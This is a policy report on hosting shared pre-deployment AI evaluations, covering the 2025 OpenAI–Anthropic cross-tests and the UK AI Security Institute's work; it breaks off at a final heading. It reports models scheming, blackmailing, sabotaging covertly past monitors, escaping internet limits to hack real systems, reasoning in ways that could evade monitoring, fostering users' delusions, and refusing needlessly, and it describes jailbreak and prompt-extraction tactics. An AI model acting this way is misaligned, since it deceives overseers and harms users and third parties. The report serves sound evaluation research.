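# Institutional Homes for Shared Pre-Deployment AI Evaluations

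## What a shared evaluation before release is, and what its host must supply

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the safeguards around it, before the developer releases the model to customers or the public. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests on their own systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its refusals hold against users who try to get round them. They also give access to some third-party evaluators, organisations that test a model they did not build and do not sell. These include two research groups, METR and Apollo Research, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute.

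These outsiders usually arrive late, when the developer already has a finished model, a launch date and test results that nobody else has seen. Outside access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer largely controls what the tests cover, who runs them, who pays, what becomes public and how to read the results. Rumman Chowdhury made a similar complaint at a 2024 workshop, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The developers' own policies support her complaint. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's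 provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

The release decision is the choice to release a model, delay it, restrict it or add safeguards first, and almost everywhere the developer makes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy as of 2025, under which the chief executive and one responsible officer decided on deployment and would inform the board before going ahead. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models,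 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither outlet attributes the decision it reported to an outside evaluation.

Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that such restraint, however responsible, leaves the public relying on the discretion of a few executives. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, replies in effect that internal teams know their systems best, and that outside assessment can complement their work without replacing it. It also concedes that few organisations can do this kind of testing rigorously and securely, which is a practical reason to share evaluations.

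In a shared evaluation, several developers, evaluators or governments share the tests, labour, cost or results. The host is the organisation that houses and governs the work. It holds the contracts and test materials and provides the secure facilities and staff. A standing institution is a host with permanent staff, budget and procedures that outlast any one model. An ad hoc coalition is a group of organisations that join for one exercise or a fixed term and have no permanent body.

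### Three senses of "shared"

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. "Shared" is also used loosely, for at least three arrangements.

Several evaluators may test one model, because a second team with its own methods may find what the first one missed. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and each had less than a week (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Reports from different teams can be combined only if the teams worked on comparable terms. When OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, their terms differed widely, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose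 parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Apollo would work inside the company for four months. Transluce, another research lab, would see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved beforehand.

One evaluator may instead run the same tests on many developers' models, so that a government or a buyer can compare the results. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, all of them already on the market. It tested two of the products on a scenario with an explosive device and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons.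 To produce comparable results, a common evaluator therefore has to use the same tasks, number of trials and level of access for every model.

Buck, in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, argues that easy comparison helps put pressure on companies but gives a company that hands over private information more to lose by being candid. He classes METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as deliberately very hard to compare across developers.

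Developers may also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Each side already has the staff and computing power, so this needs little more than an agreement between two companies. It is the only arrangement in which the evaluator competes with the company it evaluates.

### What the tests measure

Capability tests measure what a model can do. In "capture the flag", a typical cybersecurity exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A high score does not prove that the model could attack a real network, because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, such exercises may instead measure skill at puzzles.

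Behavioural tests measure how a model tends to act when it has a choice. An evaluator might give the model an office task in which a lie would hide a mistake, repeat the task many times, and count the lies. The main difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A low count is close to useless unless the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

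The GAO exercise was a safeguard test, which measures how well a product's protections hold against someone determined to get past them. All four products refused some requests or suspended accounts, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. They also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so the result is stronger evidence that the safeguards failed than that the products made an attack much easier.

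Safeguard tests and capability tests need different versions of the same model. A safeguard test is informative only if the model has the filters and refusals that customers will encounter. Those refusals interfere with a capability test, because a model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen looks the same as one that does not know the answer.

### How far in the evaluator gets

What an evaluator can conclude therefore depends on the access the developer gives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it and the time allowed, and sort access to the model by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives full access to them. The table below lists their categories, with access to internal records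 and staff as a further step.

| What the evaluator gets | What it adds | Main limit or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface, after release | Tests of the product that customers use | Safeguards hide the upper limit of ability; usage caps restrict the number of trials; any warning comes too late |
| A private interface before release | A chance to find dangers before launch | The evaluator can try only a tiny share of possible inputs |
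| A version with safeguards reduced | A way to tell "cannot" from "will not" | The evaluator, or a thief, could misuse it |
| Checkpoints (saved versions of the model from given moments in its training) | A view of how abilities and habits develop | The final model may differ from the tested one |
| Internal workings of the model | Detection of behaviour that questions alone miss | Outsiders could reconstruct parts of the design |
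| Internal records and staff | Scrutiny of monitoring, security and the reasoning behind safety claims | Trade secrets are hardest to protect here |

Deeper access to a model helps an evaluator detect rare dangerous answers that questioning alone can miss. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of missing it after a thousand attempts. An evaluator who can read the probability the model assigns to each successive word can multiply those probabilities along the answer to calculate the one-in-a-thousand figure directly. This method works only for answers the evaluator can write down in advance. For other answers, it helps to use tools such as briefly retraining the model on chosen examples to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

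Most outside tests so far fall in the middle of the table. Testers typically reach a model checkpoint through a remote interface, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, and learn little about the company around the model. In July 2026 OpenAI models got round limits on internet access during internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Testing a checkpoint could not have established whether OpenAI's own monitoring would catch them. This limitation has led to recent interest in embedded assessment, in which outsiders have access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises.

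The host has to do more when evaluators get deeper access, because developers worry about leaks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose remedies including vetted personnel, accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and tools that let an evaluator study a model's internal workings while the model stays on the developer's servers. A small research group can negotiate these safeguards once, but a host that serves several developers needs them as routine.

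### Five jobs that need not sit in one place

An evaluation involves five separable jobs: designing the tests, keeping them secret, running them, interpreting the results, and acting on them.

Designing an evaluation means deciding what counts as evidence of danger. Kalkar and colleagues would have a standards body set the criteria and minimum requirements but run no evaluations, on the principle that those who set the rules should not apply them.

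A developer that has seen the questions can train its model on the answers, so the owner of a held-out test keeps it secret. An evaluator who reaches a model through the developer's servers also sends the questions there, so the host needs a contract or a technical barrier to stop the developer from keeping them. Some material is also dangerous in itself, and GAO withheld the prompts that defeated the safeguards.

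Running tests and interpreting results require different skills. Buck calls them fact generation and evidence analysis, and he doubts that any one organisation should do both. METR and the UK institute generate facts when they test models' capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged whether the company's argument held. Buck expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the relevant facts. If he is right, an evaluator who reads the developer's evidence critically may matter more than one who runs another set of tests. However, such a review relies on documents that describe what the developer intended to build, which may differ from what it built.

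The last job is acting on the results, which includes deciding whether to release the model. For now this mostly stays with the developer, whoever does the other four jobs. Kalkar and colleagues want regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from the findings of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority has licensed or designated to check AI systems against set criteria. They insist that these findings are "evidence, not verdicts". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes that regulators might in time authorise the release of high-risk models on the basis of independent tests, or else order more testing, stronger safeguards or further training.

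### Standards for comparing hosts

This report compares the hosts on five standards: access, independence, speed, authority and staying power. Access means how deeply the evaluator can examine a model, as shown in the table above, and whether the host can count on the same depth for the next model.

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, and who can stop it from publishing. Kalkar and colleagues cite the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. A developer that hires its own evaluator can likewise switch to another if it dislikes the results.

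Speed is the time from access to a usable finding. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Leading developers now average about two months between models, according to a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so 20 business days would take nearly half that time. One response is to run a quick, cheap screening test first and use the result to decide whether a slower, deeper test is needed.

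Authority is the power to require access, or to make a release depend on the result. Few hosts have any. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The American framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published it a month after completing it. Informal pressure may have some of the effect of law, however. One critic quoted in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

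A host has staying power if it can evaluate the next model with the same tests and with people who remember the last round. It needs this because a finding applies to one version of a system, and the next version needs a new evaluation. A permanent office does not guarantee staying power. The US government reorganised its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Hatheway recounts that industry sources described the body as "sidelined".

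A host can rarely do well on all five at once, and the talks over embedded assessment in October 2026 show why. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered outsiders much deeper access than before, and both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial freedom. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Both companies disputed parts of that account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

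The conflict can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, because an evaluator may need to cite what a company regards as a trade secret to explain a risk. Deeper access therefore leaves more of the report open to dispute. One safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect each company's secrets but make it harder for a single team to examine several developers at that depth and compare them.

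## Two developers test each other's models: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most arguments over secrecy by testing only models that were already on sale. Each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Anthropic's. The exercise showed what two rivals could do with ordinary access and existing tests, but it could not inform the decision to release the models because customers were already using them.

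### The terms of the exchange

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out their working before they answer. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, was not available during the testing but had launched by the time the reports came out.

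Both companies ran their tests through the API, the interface any outside programmer can use to send text to a model. Techzine (2025) describes the access as special and temporary because each company relaxed some of the filters around its models, though the refusals trained into the models stayed in place. OpenAI had slightly more access. It could read Claude's reasoning and quoted it at length, whereas Anthropic had to leave out any test that depends on a model's private reasoning text.

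Anthropic dates the work to June and early July, so the testing took six weeks at most. The companies published their results about seven weeks later, after sharing them with each other to reduce the chance of misunderstandings. Each used its own tools, and neither gave a figure for the cost. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, helped arrange the exercise, and Apollo had helped OpenAI design some of the tests.

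### OpenAI's tests of Claude

One group of tests covered the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put the standing instructions from the product's developer (the "system prompt") above a user's requests. In the simplest test, the system prompt contained a password and users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. In a harder test, users pressed the model over several turns to break a standing instruction, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3. That comparison probably favors Claude, because OpenAI's testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models and then reused them.

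OpenAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's trained refusals. It took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it into another language or writing it in a simple code. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. They were weakest against questions phrased in the past tense. Both listed tactics for promoting racism when asked what had worked "in the past". But OpenAI's researchers read through the errors by hand and concluded that most of the gap in scores came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

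The largest difference was in hallucination, the invention of false facts. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made more errors. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models. On a separate set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models, which suggests that they differed mainly in how readily they guessed. OpenAI adds that these questions are almost trivial for current models that can browse the web, so the results have little bearing on the products most people use.

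The last group of tests looked for scheming, which OpenAI takes to include lying, cheating on a task and deliberately doing badly to avoid a penalty. It used 13 simulated jobs, each run 100 times per model. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. Average scheming rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. o3 and Opus 4 sometimes showed evaluation awareness in their reasoning, which casts doubt even on the low rates.

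### Anthropic's tests of the OpenAI models

Anthropic looked for misalignment, a tendency to act in ways that a model's developers and users would not want. Its main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help without refusing. The auditor started from 250 short instructions, invented a situation for each and played the user in long conversations. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

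GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When the system prompt encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but was more resistant, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were even more cautious. o3's caution led to needless refusals in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

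Every model except o3 also had problems with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions after a few turns. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most.

Anthropic concluded overall that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better. This is hard to reconcile with the detailed findings, in which o4-mini did worse than the Claude models on many measures, including misuse. The result for o3 also depended on the method. A second automated auditor, which chose its own lines of attack, found o3 no better than the Claude 4 models.

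Two further tests produced numbers that are easy to misread. In a scenario that gives a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenario to run it on those two models, so their figures cannot be compared with those for the others. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The other test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can carry out a harmful task alongside a harmless one without a monitoring model detecting it. The Claude models succeeded more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to general skill and to their own software, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

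### What each company learned from its rival

Neither company named a serious danger in its own models that it had learned of from the other. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, such as sycophancy and help with illicit requests. The range of situations was new to OpenAI, and included tests for whistleblowing, which was outside its priority areas. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought, discovered that luxury hotels were getting far more water than the slums, and emailed journalists. The auditor had done much to bring this about by giving the model full autonomy and planting a list of press contacts.

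Anthropic credited OpenAI with providing new evidence about alignment, robustness and instruction following, but did not name specific findings. It most likely meant the high refusal rate and the weakness to past-tense questions.

The exchange was perhaps more useful for finding faults in the tests. In one jailbreak, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 ignored the request to discriminate and gave lawful criteria for choosing tenants, which the grader marked as a failure. Such grading errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. A company that tests only its own models can easily end up with a grader that suits those models' style of refusal, and may not notice until it tests another company's models.

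There is no sign that the results changed a release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was better on sycophancy and misuse, and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise, was better than Opus 4 in both areas. Neither company attributed the improvement to the other's tests.

### Why the tests were portable and what they missed

The exchange was possible because most of the tests required only text input and output. OpenAI found them "overall straightforward to run". Anthropic's second auditor took about half an hour per investigation, so its 50 investigations of each model would have taken about 25 hours even if run one after another.

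Anthropic achieved this portability by using a simple text format it had built for Claude. When a test required a model to use a tool, such as a command line, the model had to type the command into the conversation instead of using the mechanism OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, typically by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues attribute these errors to their own set-up. They believe it did little harm to the findings on misuse and sycophancy, but it made the more elaborate tests of deception and self-preservation harder to interpret. They published no auditor scores for those tests, partly because the auditor often failed to stage the scenarios properly.

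Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with the interface that o3-pro required. To keep the comparison fair, OpenAI left out one of its own safeguards, a separate "developer message" that its models accept and Claude has no equivalent for. In a test where students try to get a maths tutor to give away the answer, o3 scored above 0.98 with that message and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, but OpenAI based the comparison on the lower scores without it. A test that runs on every company's models can therefore miss protections that only one company has.

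Both companies had also designed tests around their own models. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. Such tests are good at finding known faults in a new model but may miss faults peculiar to it. Both companies warned against precise comparisons for this reason, and because each knew its own models much better. Neither tried to estimate how likely the bad behaviour was in ordinary use, which a release decision would have to consider.

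### Whether rivals should test each other

The best argument for the exchange is that the developers are skilled at alignment testing. Bowman and colleagues point out that much of this work happens inside the companies, which publish it late or not at all. An exchange lets the companies apply their tests to more models without waiting for publication. Access is also easy to arrange, since a company only needs to open an account for its rival and switch off some filters.

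The two companies disagreed about how much effort such exchanges require. OpenAI thought that shared software and standards would make another round even easier, and saw developing them as a job for independent evaluators such as the British and American government institutes. Anthropic complained of "substantial logistical investment" and expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing. It preferred to publish its tests for anyone to use, and later released Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Many more evaluators can use open tests, but these cannot replace held-out tests.

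The most obvious objection is competition. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, Ehsan (2026) argues that a tester learns where its rival's model breaks and could use the answers to train a cheaper imitation. This objection is weak for a model already on public sale, because rivals can see its answers anyway. It is much stronger before release, when the tests would be most useful, because the rival would also learn what is coming and how good it is.

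Access also depends on relations between the two businesses. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Techzine, although both companies said this was unrelated to the tests. There was no separate host that could have kept the access open.

Others worry that rivals will be too kind to each other. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other and shutting out smaller competitors, with little gain in safety. The 2025 reports are some evidence against this, since Anthropic published results in which o3 beat its own models, and OpenAI published results in which Claude beat OpenAI's models on the instruction hierarchy. But each company chose which tests to run, and each knew the other was testing its models in return. Two companies that want to avoid regulation also share an interest in showing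 they can police themselves.

Neither company could make the other act on a finding. *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for shared safety thresholds enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer and has suggested a similar cross-testing scheme, expects companies to be pressured partly by the courts. He said that if a company released a model after a competitor had warned about it, its liability "would be enormous". Ehsan accepts this but thinks the liability would discourage companies from joining, because one that stays out never receives a written warning. He concludes that cross-testing will work only if it is compulsory for everyone. This is plausible, but he is guessing what company lawyers would advise.

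### The attempt at a second round

The two companies discussed a second round of testing. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news brief on the same story, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier that year. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The contract would not have covered unreleased models, so this round could not have informed a first release either.

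Accounts of what happened next conflict. Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the companies were still negotiating. Two days later, Ehsan wrote that they had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but his source was a podcast's summary of other reporting. None of these accounts describes a completed second exchange.

The idea still had prominent supporters. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", though Microsoft has invested in both companies and so has an interest in good relations between them. If the scheme expanded to five companies testing one another in pairs, they would need ten separate agreements, unless a permanent industry body managed a single agreement covering them all.

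## A national institute: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests competing companies' models before and after release, at public expense. As a government evaluator, it needs only one agreement with each developer and has no rival model to sell. However, it cannot require developers to submit models, and it cannot stop a release.

### Structure, money and access

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year. It has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and over £15 million for research grants. Its technical team has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 staff.

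The institute's leaders come from both government and the industry it tests. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI.

By March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). No statute requires developers to sign these agreements, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

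### From request to report

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, is the fullest description of how the institute runs a test. At that time, AISI chose models that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones, with training compute as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems.

AISI did most of the work before the model arrived, because a launch is often only days or weeks away by then. It designed, reviewed and approved its experiments in advance, and even drafted the report, including the kinds of headline claims it expected to make. It left only the final prompts and software settings until the model arrived, since each model needs some tuning to perform at its best. AISI compares this to preregistration, the practice of writing down a study's methods before collecting the data. Preparing this way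 saves time and makes it harder to decide afterwards which results count.

AISI then needed more access than an ordinary customer account provides. It wanted both the version of the model that customers would get and a "helpful-only" version, which answers without refusing. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to retrain the model on chosen examples. Before and during the tests, its staff would talk to the developer's own testers and check their results against the developer's internal ones.

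AISI and the developers both had confidential information to protect. AISI restricted information about each exercise to named staff and gave every company and test a code name. In return, it sought guarantees that developers would not log its questions. It also did not want to reveal its full methods to them.

The tests themselves followed three tiers, which AISI called a pilot and an "ideal end state":

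| Tier | Work involved | When AISI would use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Tests tuned by hand, new ways round the safeguards, some probing by experts | When light tests suggest a worrying gain in ability | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive expert probing, and sometimes trials comparing people who have AI help with people who don't | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard result | Several weeks |

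A model that triggered all three tiers would need a month or more of testing. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which by AISI's estimate is too short even for a light round of testing with proper checks and a report. As one remedy, AISI was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembled the final one, but nobody had settled how similar the two would have to be.

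AISI aimed to give its findings to the developer privately before launch, so the company could strengthen its safeguards. The public may learn of them later from AISI or from the developer's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. However, AISI has published separate accounts of only a few of the models it has tested.

### What has changed since 2024

AISI's early priorities were misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. It now also studies whether models behave as their developers intend, and whether people could oversee a model that doesn't.

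The light tier has become harder to defend. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A modern model can work on a problem for hours, and it often succeeds only if the tester pays for that much computing. A model that fails a cheap test for lack of computing time would never trigger the deeper one. AISI had listed such false negatives as an open question in 2024. It has since released a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which should save some money.

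### The joint tests with the United States in 2024

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and expert staff. They carried out two joint pre-deployment evaluations later that year, publishing results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

The first report appeared less than four weeks after AISI described its tiers, so the timings in that description are a fair guide to what a thorough joint round would have required. Joint testing appeals to developers because one round of access can satisfy two governments. The arrangement has continued since the American institute changed its name and role. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

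### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed the model was too powerful for general release. AISI published its own results later that month.

The first part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in sequence across many machines, so AISI had also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack.

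One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

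AISI cautioned that its ranges had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one. The model was also still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit for each attempt, so its scores were probably too low.

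A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. The new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI could measure the change because it still had the ranges and access to the model.

The same tests also allow comparisons between companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and passed 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%, and that difference is larger than the gap between the models, so it is safer to treat the two as level. Both scored well above GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

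### An accident during testing, and GPT-6 Astra

During AISI's own cyber tests in July 2026, models that were supposed to attack a simulated network took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, though researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours. AISI worked with GitHub, the code-hosting site where some of the actions took place, to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

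The accident suggests that a government laboratory is not necessarily a safe place to test dangerous models. AISI disclosed the accident and reported on 1 October that it had made security changes but had more work to do.

AISI also designed a new test around this kind of behaviour and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released that model on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra touched, so it could not reach a real system. AISI wanted to know whether Astra would stay within the exercise or attack outside software projects to get the answer.

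AISI reported on 28 September that Astra went out of bounds more often than earlier OpenAI models. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

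Evaluation awareness makes these figures hard to interpret, since Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. But AISI noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, and it began further experiments to find out how much a model's belief that it is in a simulation matters. A second test was more reassuring, as AISI found no sabotage when Astra worked on safety research inside an imaginary AI company.

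AISI also examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. This is harder if a model can reason without writing and can control what it writes, because it can more easily leave out a bad plan. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems with a "time horizon" (a measure of difficulty) of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

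AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed. AISI could not finish the tests in which Astra would act over many steps, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra separately.

OpenAI's interface is supposed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. This affected AISI's own safety, because it planned to use such summaries to monitor models during its cyber tests. AISI had good reason to want them after July, but it depends on the developer to provide them.

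### Whether the findings changed a release

OpenAI launched Astra with AISI's concerns in the accompanying document. Its own tests had also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but it justified the launch on the grounds that Astra was more likely to respect safety and security restrictions. The release included a new system for monitoring misbehaviour, but OpenAI said that its internal use of the model had shaped those safeguards.

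The Mythos Preview case is no clearer. Anthropic had announced the model before AISI published its results, and AISI's account does not mention any change to the safeguards or the launch. AISI says more generally that early access lets it support companies' "safety-related decisions", but gives no example.

Some of this silence follows from the procedure. If AISI reports a weakness in private and the developer fixes it before launch, neither has to tell the public. AISI may therefore have more influence than outsiders can see. But Parliament and taxpayers cannot check whether it does, and it would be a mistake to assume that private feedback changed a release when no specific fix has been named.

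### The case for a public institute

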